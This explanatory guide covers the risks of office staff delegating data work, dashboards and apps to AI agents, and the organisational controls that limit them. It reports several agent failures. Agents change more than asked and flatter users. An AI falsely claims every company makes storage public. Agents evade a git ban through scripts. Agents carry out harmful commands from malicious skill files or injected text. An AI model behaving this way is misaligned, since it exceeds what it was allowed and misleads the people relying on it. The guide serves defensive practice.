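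The figures in the last two rows may be low because these failures are rare, or because people experienced them without noticing. The study cannot show which, because participants gave their opinions on how noticeable the failures were but were not tested on noticing them. Participants who had experienced a failure considered it easier to notice than did those who only thought it plausible, so people may overestimate how hard it is to notice a failure they have not experienced.

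Users can also fail to recall problems they have experienced. Of the 16 people who assessed excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but none of the 73 participants mentioned it when asked at the start to describe a failure. An analyst who recalls no problems therefore cannot conclude that her agent has behaved well.

The sample leans towards technical work, with 45% software engineers and 32% researchers, but one participant described a habit that suits office staff equally well. After an agent changed more than requested, this participant began reviewing every change before accepting it instead of relying on the agent's summary. The analyst can do this in a spreadsheet by opening the earlier version next to the new one.

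### Asking an AI to review the work

Asking the agent to check its own work is quick and requires no technical knowledge. The agent can catch errors this way, but if it finds none, the work may still be wrong.

#### The same conversation, a new one or a different model

When the model checks its work in a new conversation, it no longer sees its earlier reasoning, including any mistaken assumption. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether this matters by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then having Claude Opus 4.6 review them.

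| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| First review in the original conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Second review in the original conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Review in a new conversation | 27.1% | 31.5% |

On a score that combines both columns, a review in a new conversation did clearly better than a second review in the old one, but not reliably better than a single review there. If the analyst has already asked the agent to check its work once, she should start a new conversation instead of asking again in the old one.

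A second review may catch more errors if a different model does it. In a follow-up experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), two reviews by the same model caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model caught 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, were not reliably worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

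Both papers warrant caution. Song wrote them alone, neither has been peer reviewed, and he excluded one set of results because he could not confirm that a model had written them. The models are also several generations old.

In a new conversation, Opus 4.6 found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the errors about whether the work suited its intended setting. Someone has to tell the model that a customer buys only at Christmas, for example, so the analyst's own checks can catch some of the errors that AI review was worst at finding.

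#### Newer models on code

AI agents have become better at finding bugs in code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of known bugs in its five main findings, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6. Human reviewers caught 50% by design, because the test used equal numbers of bugs that people had found before release and bugs found later. Human and AI findings together covered 82.1% of the bugs. Agents did less well on large industrial projects.

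Results for security flaws are similar. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gave agents 265 code changes that each introduced a vulnerability. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of them and GLM 5.3 found 74.7%, so both missed more than a fifth.

A model may also find flaws in its own code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers returned 89 pieces of code with proven vulnerabilities to the models that had written them and asked for a security review, and the models flagged 70. This supports asking explicitly for a security review, even if the only model available is the one that wrote the code.

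The wording of the request also affects how many errors a model finds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that adding one sentence telling the model to verify the work roughly doubled the number of errors it detected in scientific papers. The two models tested were old, and they missed most of the errors even with the added sentence.

#### Does a model favour its own work?

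Researchers disagree on how much this affects a review. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) notes that models tend to prefer their own writing when they score its quality, but its tests found little or no such preference when a model had to accept a correction that a computer could verify. The analyst should therefore ask for findings she can test, such as "row 118 counts the March order twice", and give little weight to a general judgement that the workbook looks accurate.

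*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection of code, but concedes that a model may approve faulty work without indicating uncertainty and may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to produce. The paper's main remedy is to require agreement among several independent agents, preferably based on different models. For the analyst, this means sending customer data to another vendor, so the company must have approved the second product too. She can reduce the exposure by removing names and contact details first.

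#### How agreement with the user misleads

A reviewing model may also defer to the person who requested the review. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, suggest that models do this because they give a user's statement more weight than the evidence supports. The same process lets a model use a correct hint, so a vendor that suppresses the process may make the model worse at accepting valid corrections.

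The effect can reduce accuracy. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models exercises with a wrong answer suggested by the user. Accuracy fell in every configuration tested, and some models that did well without the suggestion became highly vulnerable when it was included. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models agreed more when users made a statement than when they asked a question, especially if the user wrote in the first person.

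The analyst can change how she asks:

| Misleading request | Better request |
|---|---|
| "I've checked this list and it looks right. Can you confirm?" | "Which rows in this list could be wrong, and how can I check each one?" |
| "I think the sales total is too high." | "Work out the sales total from these orders and show each step." |
| "The dashboard is secure, isn't it?" | "Who can open this dashboard, and which setting controls that?" |

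The second misleading request can cause the opposite error, because a model that defers to her suspicion may find a fault in a correct total.

#### Reviewing the agent's actions

A model that reviews only the finished workbook cannot detect whether the agent also sent an email. It needs the activity record from the original session, which the analyst may have to export or ask IT for. She should also give the model her original request and list of expected changes, then ask it to identify every action that falls outside them.

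A model is well suited to reviewing the agent's record because it can go through hundreds of technical entries quickly and translate them into plain language. But the record may include injected instructions from the web pages the agent read. *The End of Code Review* warns that instructions hidden in code can manipulate a reviewing agent, and instructions in a record could do the same. The reviewing session should therefore have no connectors, no web access and no permission to change files.

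None of these studies tested whether a model can find unauthorised actions in the record of an ordinary office task, so its detection rate on such tasks is unknown. The analyst should treat the model's findings as leads and confirm each one in the file's version history, the Sent folder or the sharing settings.

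## Publishing a dashboard or small application

After checking her workbook, the analyst asks the agent to turn it into a dashboard for the sales team. The dashboard runs on an internet-accessible server, so a wrong setting can expose the data to strangers without anyone sending it to them.

Employees in non-technical jobs already build such tools. ITPro's *The new shadow IT* cites a September 2026 Pave survey in which 22% of respondents had built an app with AI and used it for work. The respondents were US employees who use AI at work and have jobs outside IT, software engineering and cybersecurity. The share of all staff would be lower, because the survey excluded people who do not use AI.

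### What changes when other people can open the page

| Matter | Question | What could go wrong at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Who is this visitor? | The page opens for anyone who has the address |
| Authorisation | May this person see or change this record? | A sales representative for the North edits customers in the South |
| Secret keys | Where does the app keep its database password? | The agent writes it into code that every visitor's browser downloads |
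| Storage | Who can open the files behind the page? | The page has a login, but the workbook it uses has a public link |
| Updates | Who installs security fixes? | A package the app uses has a known flaw that nobody repairs |
| Owner | Who can correct the app or turn it off? | The analyst changes jobs and the list stays online |

The IT department has usually already made most of the security decisions that affect a workbook saved in the sales folder. When an employee publishes an app, she and the agent make those decisions, and she may not notice when the agent makes one.

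### A finished page with open data

Suppose the agent builds a dashboard with a login page and a chart of at-risk customers by region. The analyst signs in, sees that the figures match her workbook and sends the link to eight sales representatives.

To draw the chart, each visitor's browser requests data from a separate address:

```text
https://dashboard.example/api/customers?region=north
```

The server replies with a record like this for every customer in the North:

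```json
{"customer_id": 1041, "region": "North", "at_risk": true,
 "contact": "J. Shah", "credit_limit": 5000}
```

The chart shows only that 80 customers in the North are at risk, but the browser has received the contact names and credit limits of all 1,450. Anyone who opens the browser's developer tools, which list what a page has downloaded, can read them.

The dashboard could have two further faults that do not change how it looks:

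- The agent put the login check on the page but not on the data address. A stranger who opens that address gets the records without a password.
- The server checks that a visitor has signed in, but not which records that person may see. A representative for the North can change "north" to "south" in the address and read another 1,550 records.

The server therefore has to check every request for data, as well as the login. It should also send only what the page needs. If the dashboard shows regional totals, the analyst can upload only those totals, so the app has no customer records to leak. In TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore*, Tom Levi of the security company CYE says staff may connect a whole folder when the tool needs only five fields.

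#### A login that lets everyone in

The security company Claroc found a similar fault when it tested Grok, the AI assistant made by SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). According to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026), the researchers had Grok build a customer list for a four-person sales team, using invented data. Grok added sign-in buttons without being asked, but its code made everyone who signed in a team member before checking whether they were one, so everyone passed. Using an uninvited account, the researchers viewed every customer, edited one record and deleted another.

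A second test app, a contact list, had no sign-in. The researchers opened it in a private browser window and added an entry, which then appeared for the next visitor.

Two apps are too few to show how often Grok makes such mistakes, but the customer list is a useful warning. Someone in the analyst's position would probably assume from the sign-in buttons that the app was secure.

#### Keys in the page's code

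An app needs a key or password to reach its database. If the agent puts it in the code that runs in the browser, every visitor receives a copy. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount* describes an employee timesheet app whose downloadable code contained readable passwords for 18 accounts, including administrator accounts.

A database service may issue a key that is meant to be public and only identifies the project. The service then relies on row-level security to decide which records each visitor can read. If nobody has turned that protection on, anyone with the key may be able to access the whole database.

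In February 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz reported that they had found a Supabase key in the code of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and that its database had no row-level security. They could read and change the data, which included about 1.5 million access tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses and private messages. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had said publicly that he had written none of the code himself.

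A non-specialist who finds a key in her dashboard should ask for help, because she probably can't tell whether the key is safe to publish.

### Default settings and links that strangers can find

An AI app builder writes an app and puts it online, so an employee can publish it without help from IT. The builder's default sharing setting matters because a busy user may accept it without thinking.

In the paid Grok account that Claroc used, clicking Publish offered three settings: "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you". The default was "Anyone with the link". When Claroc shared an app from ChatGPT's app builder, the default was "Only me".

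Cybernews' *Grok's security blind spot exposed users and Musk's company secrets* reports SpaceXSI's response that apps stay private until their creators choose to share them. This is consistent with Claroc's finding that an app is private before its creator clicks Publish. But a creator who clicks Publish and accepts the option already selected opens the app to everyone who has the address.

#### Why a link is not a password

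The launch announcement on the xAI website treats "anyone with the link" and "the whole internet" as separate choices. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a stranger can find the link:

1. Grok gives each app its own name in front of grok.me, usually four random words.
2. When someone opens the app, their computer looks up the full name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory.
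3. Some services record these lookups, and anyone with an account can search the records.

A name made of four random words is hard to guess, but that gives no protection once the name is in a searchable list. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* explains that Google puts the random part of a shared link after the domain name, where DNS does not record it. Asaf Aprozper, Claroc's chief technology officer, acknowledged that outsiders can also find addresses from the app builders Lovable, Bolt and Replit through DNS records. He said Grok was where his team had found by far the most sensitive company data.

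#### What Claroc found

Claroc found 37,571 working Grok apps and tried to load the first page of each without signing in. It could open 35,578 of them, or 94.7%.

Most of the open apps were games, calculators and similar pages that their creators may well have meant to be public, so the 94.7% figure does not measure how often people exposed an app by mistake. About one in ten of the open apps, or roughly 3,500, contained internal business or personal data. The researchers rated the exposure as high or critical in about 2% of the open apps, or roughly 700. One app held records of 3,784 medical examinations of workers at a Peruvian construction company.

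Staff at SpaceXSI and the social network X had built 24 of the open apps, including a sales map of 594 accounts. If employees of the company behind the product can publish confidential material this way, a warning to "be careful" is unlikely to be enough for an analyst at a wholesaler. SpaceXSI took down those 24 apps but, according to Claroc, not those of other users.

The scan may have missed apps that nobody had opened, since they would leave no DNS record. The results therefore describe apps in use better than they describe everything people have built with Grok.

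### The Red Access scan

In May 2026, the Israeli security company Red Access published *The Shadow Builders*, a report on material that people had put online with vibe-coding tools. The company gives its main figures in a contributed article for The Hacker News (2026):

| Group | Number | Share of the group above |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly accessible web assets | over 380,000 | – |
| Assets that looked corporate | about 5,000 | about 1.3% |
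| Corporate assets with sensitive data and no basic access controls | over 2,000 | about 40% |

Press reports differ on the middle group of about 5,000. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) says that about 5,000 assets contained sensitive corporate data, and ITPro gives the same figure. Red Access's own description is the better guide: the 5,000 were corporate apps, and 2,000 of them held sensitive data. TechTarget reports the same.

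#### How the apps were found and classified

Dor Zvi, the chief executive of Red Access, told Axios that his team found the apps while researching shadow AI for customers. The assets came from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Zvi said Google and other search engines had indexed many of them, so people could find them by accident.

The company's article doesn't explain how the researchers decided that an asset "looked corporate" or which data they counted as sensitive. Both decisions affect the 40% figure. It could be too high because an app full of customer records is easier to recognise as corporate than an empty form, or too low if the researchers missed leaks in apps with a harmless first page.

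#### Why 40% is not a rate for all corporate apps

The scan covered only publicly accessible apps. Suppose employees have built 50,000 corporate apps and 45,000 of them have a working login. A search of the public web finds the other 5,000. If 2,000 of these contain sensitive data, they make up 40% of the apps found, but only 4% of all the apps.

Nobody knows the real total, so an employer can't use the scan to estimate how likely its staff are to expose data. But the scan does suggest that there are enough exposed apps to justify an employer looking for its own.

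#### How far to trust the figures

Red Access sells software that monitors employees' browser sessions, and its article ends by offering a free audit. Lovable and Base44 objected that Red Access had not given them the web addresses they needed to investigate, and Base44 added that the owners of two apps had made them public on purpose. Amjad Masad of Replit said people should expect a public app to be accessible, and that users could change the privacy setting with one click.

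Masad's answer is fair for someone who meant to publish a public page, but it does not help an employee who thought only her team could open her page. Researchers told Axios that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting.

Axios confirmed several of the exposures itself, but the totals depend on Red Access's own count. The exposed data included internal financial information from a Brazilian bank, details of clinical trials in the UK, and unredacted customer service conversations from a British supplier of cabinets. Some of the apps went offline after the companies learned of the problem.

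Some of the apps may also have given any visitor administrator rights. Red Access told TechTarget that this happened in a "meaningful number of cases" but gave no figure.

### When the AI suggests the insecure option

Default settings are one cause, but an AI tool may also recommend an open setting because it is the easiest way to make an app work. In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) describe two such cases at Thoughtworks, the technology consultancy where they work.

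A marketing employee at Thoughtworks used Gemini, Replit's AI and Claude to build a prototype that assembled videos in the company's style. Thoughtworks wanted to make it available to its 10,000 employees, so it asked a team of AI engineers in the marketing department to prepare it.

#### Public storage

The AI recommended making the app's storage bucket (an online folder for its files) public. When the team objected, the AI replied that every company did this. It offered a secure alternative only after the team firmly refused. Public access could have exposed unreleased brand material and data about the company's audience.

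#### An over-powerful service account

A service account is a login for a program rather than a person. The prototype's account had the Access Token Creator role, which let it create temporary credentials and use them to reach databases and other resources unrelated to making videos. The team noticed the role before running the code.

#### What people had to know to catch the problems

Recognising the risk of the public folder required little technical knowledge. A marketer could have asked who would be able to open the files and seen that "anyone" was the wrong answer. She would also have needed the confidence to reject the AI's claim about what other companies do, which is harder for someone who assumes the AI knows more than she does.

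Assessing the service account required specialist knowledge, because the role's name does not make clear how much access the temporary credentials give. Someone had to know how the cloud provider's permissions work, which resources the account could reach and which of those the app needed. A marketer could have asked why the app needed the role, but might not have been able to judge the answer.

The account covers two incidents at one company, so it cannot show how often AI tools make such suggestions. In both cases, people stopped the change before it caused harm. A non-specialist working alone might have caught only the public folder.

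Koul and colleagues recommend giving the AI a file of security rules at the start of each session, but warn that it can misunderstand or ignore the rules. They therefore also want automatic checks to block unsafe code before anyone can publish it.

### A benchmark of working and secure code

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an agent's code works but has a security flaw. Its benchmark, first released in December 2025, has 186 tasks from real open-source projects.

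#### How the test works

The researchers built each task from a flaw that programmers had once made and later repaired:

1. They found a change that fixed a security flaw in a feature, such as a password check.
2. They went back to the version before the fix and removed the feature.
3. They asked an agent to build the feature from a description of what it should do. The description did not mention security.
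4. They ran one set of tests to see whether the feature worked and another to see whether it was secure.

The researchers confirmed that the flawed version passed the first set of tests and failed the second, while the repaired version passed both. This makes it unlikely that a solution fails the security tests just because the feature does not work. They also checked the security tests by hand so that an agent could pass with a different but equally safe method.

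#### Results

The best combination of model and software, Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent, produced working code for 57% of the tasks (about 106 features), but the code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of the tasks (about 22 features). Someone who tried out the 106 working features might have approved all of them.

The result does not show that agents write less secure code than people, because the researchers chose only features that human programmers had first built with a flaw. Those original versions would all fail the security tests. The projects also averaged 236,000 lines of code, making them much larger than a sales dashboard. Scans of developers' saved changes, such as those in *SWE-chat*, are a better guide to how often flaws occur in everyday work.

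#### Why security reminders helped little

Zhao and colleagues tried asking the agent to identify the likely types of weakness before it wrote the code, and also tried telling it exactly which type the task involved. The code became more secure, but the share of solutions that worked fell by about seven percentage points. They conclude that such hints do not solve the problem.

A likely reason is that naming a weakness does not show the agent where it will arise or how to prevent it without breaking the feature. An analyst who writes "make the dashboard secure" gives even less information than the researchers did. It would be more useful to give the agent a specific requirement that she can test afterward, such as "the server must refuse any request for customer data from someone who is not on this list of eight people".

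#### Newer models

Claude 4 Sonnet came out in May 2025, and Anthropic has replaced it several times, so the 11.8% is not an estimate for Opus 5.5 or other current models. The tests in the previous section showed that newer models find many flaws when asked to review code, but that does not mean they avoid those flaws when building an app. As late as November 2026, an AI app builder could still produce a login that did not work, as Claroc's customer list shows.

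### A release check the analyst can do alone

The analyst should run this check before she adds any real data. She can fill the dashboard with ten invented customers and give one a name that is easy to search for, such as "Zebra Lampshades".

1. Reduce the data. List the fields that the page needs and remove the rest. If colleagues need only regional totals, upload only the totals.
2. Read the sharing setting. Choose named people or "Only me", even if the app builder has selected something else. Do not rely on a secret link.
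3. Open the dashboard as a stranger. Use a private browser window on a phone that is not connected to the company network. The app should show a login page and no data. Try the addresses of inner pages and downloadable files as well, because the login may protect only the front page.
4. Sign in as someone who was not invited. Use a personal email account that is not on the list. The app should refuse it. This test would have caught the fault in Claroc's customer list.
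5. Ask a colleague with fewer rights to sign in. They should try to find and edit a record that they are not supposed to see. If the web address contains a region or customer number, they should change it and see whether another record appears.
6. Search the page's code. On the login page, right-click, choose View Page Source and search for "Zebra", "password" and "secret". If the invented customer appears, the page is sending out data before anyone signs in.
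7. Name an owner and an end date. Write down who will maintain the dashboard and when that person will turn it off or review it.

If any test fails, she should keep the app private and get help. After the agent changes the app, she should repeat steps 2 to 6, because fixing one part can change a setting in another.

A pass does not prove that the dashboard is secure. View Page Source shows only part of the code, and steps 3 to 5 test only the addresses she and her colleague thought to try. An attacker could find another address that the server leaves open.

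### What needs a specialist

The analyst should ask IT for a review if the dashboard contains real customer records, connects to a company database or lets people change anything. A page of regional totals may not need a review if the company's rules allow her to publish it.

| Point | Question for the specialist |
|---|---|
| Data requests | Does the server check the person's identity and rights every time, including at addresses the page does not display? |
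| Keys | Which keys does the browser receive, and what does each one allow? |
| Database access | Is the app's account read-only, and is row-level security on? |
| Service accounts | Can the app create credentials or reach systems it does not need? |
| Storage | Can anyone open the files, backups or earlier versions directly? |
| Packages | Are they genuine, and who will install security fixes? |
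| Access records | If the data leaks, can the company find out who opened it? |

She can speed up the review by providing the list of fields, the names of the people who need access and the results of her own tests. She also has to state that the sales team should see credit limits only for its own region, because the specialist may not know this.

She may also not need to build a new app. If the company already has dashboard software with a staff login, she can publish the table there, and IT already handles the login, storage and updates. She would have less control over the design and might have to wait for access, but she would only need to check who can open the dashboard and which data it contains.

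## What an organisation should restrict, review and prepare for

Most of the precautions so far depend on the analyst remembering them. Her employer can decide which jobs staff may give to an agent, set limits that still work when an employee misses something, and prepare for an incident.

### Which jobs staff may delegate

Before starting a job, an employee can answer four questions:

1. Will the agent see personal or confidential data?
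2. Can the agent change shared records, or send anything to other people or systems?
3. Will it read text that outsiders can write, such as web pages, emails or support tickets?
4. Will the result go online as a new page or app?

The answers decide who has to approve the job:

| Answers | Approver |
|---|---|
| No to all four | The employee |
| Yes to one | The owner of the data or system, usually a manager |
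| Yes to two or more | The owner and an IT or security specialist |
| Yes to 1, 2 and 3 together | Nobody, until the employee splits the job |

The last row overrides the one above it. It describes the combination that Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

The answers have to reflect what the agent could do, which may be more than the employee plans to ask for. If the email connector is switched on, the answer to question 2 is yes even when the job involves no email.

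An approval should cover a type of task for a fixed period, such as six months, and end early if the data or tools change. If managers had to approve every run, they would probably tire of the requests as employees tire of permission prompts.

The four questions do not cover everything. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with five other agencies, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A company could therefore require a person to confirm every payment and permanent deletion, regardless of the answers to the four questions. The agencies also want the people who design or run the system to decide when an action needs human approval, so the analyst should not ask the agent which row applies.

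#### The wholesaler's four stages

| Stage | Yes to | Approver | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | Sales director | Read-only account, no ticket text, no web access |
| Workbook | 1 | Sales director, in the same approval | The agent works on copies, and the analyst shares the file herself |
| Websites | 3 | The analyst's manager, after the data protection team's check | A script saves the pages, and the agent reads them offline without customer records |
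| Dashboard | 1 and 4 | Sales director and head of IT | The dashboard has passed the release check |

If the analyst gave all four stages to one agent in one session, the answer to every question would be yes and nobody could approve the job. If the analyst splits the job, one manager can decide whether to approve three of the stages.

The dashboard needs two approvers because neither can judge all of it. The sales director knows whether a representative should see credit limits, and the head of IT can find out whether the server enforces that rule. If the dashboard shows only regional totals and the sales director agrees that they are not confidential, only question 4 remains and the owner can approve the dashboard alone.

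The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also recommends that, before an agent starts work, a company should know who owns the system, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In a small company, one person may do several of these jobs, but the analyst still needs that person's name and phone number.

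### How national agencies' advice differs

In October 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *Managing security risks in vibe coding*, a guide for anyone who uses or oversees vibe coding. It recommends that organisations increase review, testing and approval as the risk rises. A prototype or internal tool that uses no sensitive data is near the low end of the risk spectrum. A login system that handles passwords or personal information is near the high end, as is one that supports critical infrastructure.

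The wholesaler's dashboard is an internal tool, but it has a login and holds contact names, so it belongs towards the high end.

The joint guidance that the Australian agency published in May is stricter. The six agencies, from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued its own edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July with the same restriction.

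The two Canadian documents differ partly because the joint guidance covers agents that act inside a company's systems, where a mistake can take effect at once, while the October advice covers code, which someone can review before anyone uses it. The analyst's database query falls under the joint guidance, and her dashboard falls mainly under the October advice.

The UK's advice has also varied by subject. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reports that in March 2026 the NCSC warned that AI-generated code posed "intolerable risks" for many organisations. The NCSC's interim advice on agents in August was more permissive. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, a company should first decide how much autonomy an agent will have and how much risk is acceptable. It should always run the agent in a sandbox and be able to halt it immediately.

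| Guidance | Main test | Effect on the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, May 2026 | Is the task low-risk and non-sensitive? | Read strictly, rules out the query on real customer records |
| UK interim advice, August 2026 | Is the risk acceptable, and can the company contain and stop the agent? | Could allow the query in a restricted session |
| Canadian advice on vibe coding, October 2026 | Does the level of oversight match the risk? | Could allow the dashboard after a thorough review |

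A wholesaler can reasonably treat the joint guidance's restriction to low-risk tasks as a starting point, but it should have a specific reason and specific limits for each exception. Applied strictly, the restriction would rule out much of the work that makes agents useful in an office, and the agencies wrote it for critical infrastructure as well as ordinary industry. They also recommend starting with low-risk tasks and expanding gradually, and requiring human approval before an agent deletes critical records or resets a system. The approval requirement would have little purpose if agents only ever did low-risk work.

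The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is necessary. If the sales team only needs a monthly list, the company can avoid the dashboard and its risks.

### A scoring framework: ARC

Some organisations may want a more formal method. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published one in July. An assessor scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions:

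- How it works: autonomy, decision scope, whether its actions trigger further actions, memory, and control over other agents.
- What it can reach: authority to act, number of systems, sensitivity of the data, and routes by which data can leave.
- What could follow: scale of harm, reversibility, and harm from combining pieces of information.

An agent is high risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or has full autonomy. This rule prevents an average from hiding a serious risk. An agent with a 2 but no 3 is medium risk, and an agent is low risk only if it scores 1 on every dimension. Low-risk agents need measures such as documentation and logs, while medium-risk agents also need measures such as a way to shut them down. High-risk agents may need outside validation and board approval.

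ARC also calculates an average score, but under the published rules the average never changes an agent's tier, because any agent that averages 1.5 or more must already have a 2 or a 3 on at least one dimension.

#### Whether anyone has tested it

The paper reports no test of whether ARC's tiers are reliable or predict harm. Its worked examples use hypothetical agents, and Liu and colleagues call the scores illustrative. They say members of their community "stress-tested" a list of coding assistants' capabilities, but they give no results, and the list does not affect the tier.

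The paper's scoring of transaction agents shows why testing matters. The paper describes these agents as executing purchases and payments, yet gives them a 1 for authority to act, which the scoring table defines as "read-only or advisory". Full authority to execute transactions scores 3, which would move them from medium to high risk.

The analyst's query has a similar problem. ARC scores confidential data as 2 and regulated data as 3, but a customer list with contact names is both. One assessor could rate the query medium risk and another could send it to the board. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend on interpretation and that an assessment can go out of date as the agent changes.

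A useful test would be to have several people score the same agents independently, then track whether agents in the high tier cause more incidents. Until someone does this, a company can use the twelve dimensions as a checklist, especially for matters the four questions leave out, such as memory. It should not treat the tier as a measured level of risk.

### Limits that do not depend on the user

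Some controls that look technical still depend on the agent's cooperation. Vyskočil and colleagues cite reports of agents that were banned from using `git`, a program for tracking changes to code, but did the same thing through a script. They have also seen agents disobey an instruction, apologise and disobey it again. A second AI supervising the first can help, but an attacker may be able to deceive both.

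The seven measures below are applied outside the agent and address the three routes to harm: mistakes, insecure methods (including overreach) and injected instructions.

| Measure | Route to harm it stops or limits | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent account | All three, beyond what the account can reach | Jobs that need the employee's own mailbox or files |
| Short-lived credentials | Overreach or injected instructions that use an old key after the job | Overnight and scheduled jobs, unless someone renews the access |
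| Approved connectors | Injected instructions in unsafe add-ons, and the agent's choice of an insecure service | Trying a new tool on the day an employee finds it |
| Isolated workspace | Mistakes and malicious code that would reach other files | Editing shared documents live, or working across desktop applications |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Injected instructions and insecure methods that send data out | Live web research, installing packages and sending results |
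| Logs | None at the time, but they help reveal all three afterwards | Using personal accounts or tools that keep no usable record |
| Restorable backups | Mistakes and overreach that change or delete data, but not leaks | Very little, except letting the agent manage the backups |

#### Accounts and credentials

A separate account helps only if its permissions are narrow. The joint guidance describes a fictional purchasing agent that receives broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, with no later review. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted account performed every action. At the wholesaler, the administrator should give the customer-list agent its own read-only account instead of sharing one powerful account among all the company's agents.

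Short-lived credentials expire after a set time or when the job ends. They would limit a failure like the one at PocketOS, where the agent found a powerful token on the user's computer. They give little protection during the job, because a hijacked agent can copy a customer table in minutes.

Keeping the key where the agent cannot read it is safer still. Vyskočil and colleagues point out that an agent could leak even the key it uses to contact its own model. A small program outside the workspace can add the key to each permitted request, so the agent can use the service without holding the key. Setting this up takes specialist work, and a hijacked agent can still misuse any request the program permits.

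#### Workspaces and outbound traffic

An isolated workspace might be a virtual machine that contains only copies of the files for one job. The agent can make mistakes there without affecting the shared drive. But the finished file has to leave the workspace and can carry a macro or a web-connected formula, so the checks on the workbook are still necessary.

The company can block all outbound traffic by default and permit only particular addresses. The agent has to reach its model, so a complete block is rarely possible unless the model runs on the company's own computers. An attacker could also send data out through any permitted address. PromptArmor showed this by extracting files from Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own service.

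This is the most disruptive of the seven measures because so much office work involves the web. A company could offer two standard workspaces, one with customer data but no web access and one with web access but no customer data. The analyst would then only have to choose a workspace, instead of finding and disabling each connector herself.

#### Logs and backups

The agent must not be able to change its own logs. The joint guidance gives the example of a maintenance agent that installs security updates and also deletes the firewall's records when a malicious employee asks it to. The agencies recommend storing logs where agents have no write access and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.

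Logs of an agent's work can contain customer records and employees' private messages. The organisation should limit who can read them and delete them on a fixed schedule, but keep them long enough to investigate an incident discovered months later.

The company should keep backups out of the agent's reach and test them regularly, as Grigorev now does. A backup can restore 4,800 overwritten customer records, but it can't undo their disclosure to a stranger.

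### Why IT should approve skills and other add-ons

A skill can give an agent harmful instructions as easily as useful ones. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) worked with Transurban, a toll-road company, and tested two coding agents that its staff could use. The tests used 2,826 skills that looked routine but contained a harmful command.

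Across 5,629 completed runs, Google's Gemini CLI attempted the harmful command about 96% of the time and Qwen Code about 72–74%. The agents explicitly recognised a danger in only about 2% of all runs. In most failed attacks, the agent overlooked the harmful step or mentioned it without carrying it out.

The experiment took place in a controlled environment and did not include Claude Code or Codex, so the percentages do not apply to every product. A panel of three AI models judged the runs. Their combined verdicts agreed well with human judgements, but the figure for Qwen is less certain because the three models agreed with one another no better than chance on the Qwen runs.

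Every skill in the test was malicious, which is far from true of the skills that people find online. The paper cites an earlier study that examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. If the wholesaler's staff installed 200 different skills chosen at random, the chance of at least one malicious skill would be:

```text
1 − (1 − 157/98,380)^200 ≈ 0.27
```

The estimated chance is about 27%. The true chance could be lower if staff choose well-known skills, or higher if attackers imitate those skills or the study missed some malicious ones. Even a small risk per skill adds up across a company, and the experiment suggests that some agents will seldom stop a malicious skill.

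An employee who cannot read code is badly placed to check a skill. A skill with no program in it is not necessarily safe either, because its ordinary text can tell the agent to run a command. An approval system moves the decision to someone who can judge it:

1. The employee asks for a skill or connector and explains what she needs it for.
2. IT checks who published it, what it reads, what it runs and where it sends data.
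3. IT puts the approved version in a company library, and staff install it only from there.
4. IT checks each new version before replacing the old one.

The fourth step matters because, as Vyskočil and colleagues note, trustworthy software can become malicious in a minor update. But a delay in checking can hold back a security fix, so IT should review security fixes first.

The rule should also cover skills that colleagues write or pass on. Engineers at Transurban commonly copy skill files between projects, and the researchers found that such files rarely get the same checks as other software. One review of the library can serve everyone who uses it, so it is a better use of a specialist's time than reviewing each employee's work separately.

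### Prohibition, supervision or wide access

Employers disagree about how much of this work non-specialists should delegate at all.

#### The case for prohibition

A leak cannot be undone, and non-specialists often can't foresee one. If the companies that build agents struggle to keep them within set limits, a wholesaler has little chance of doing better.

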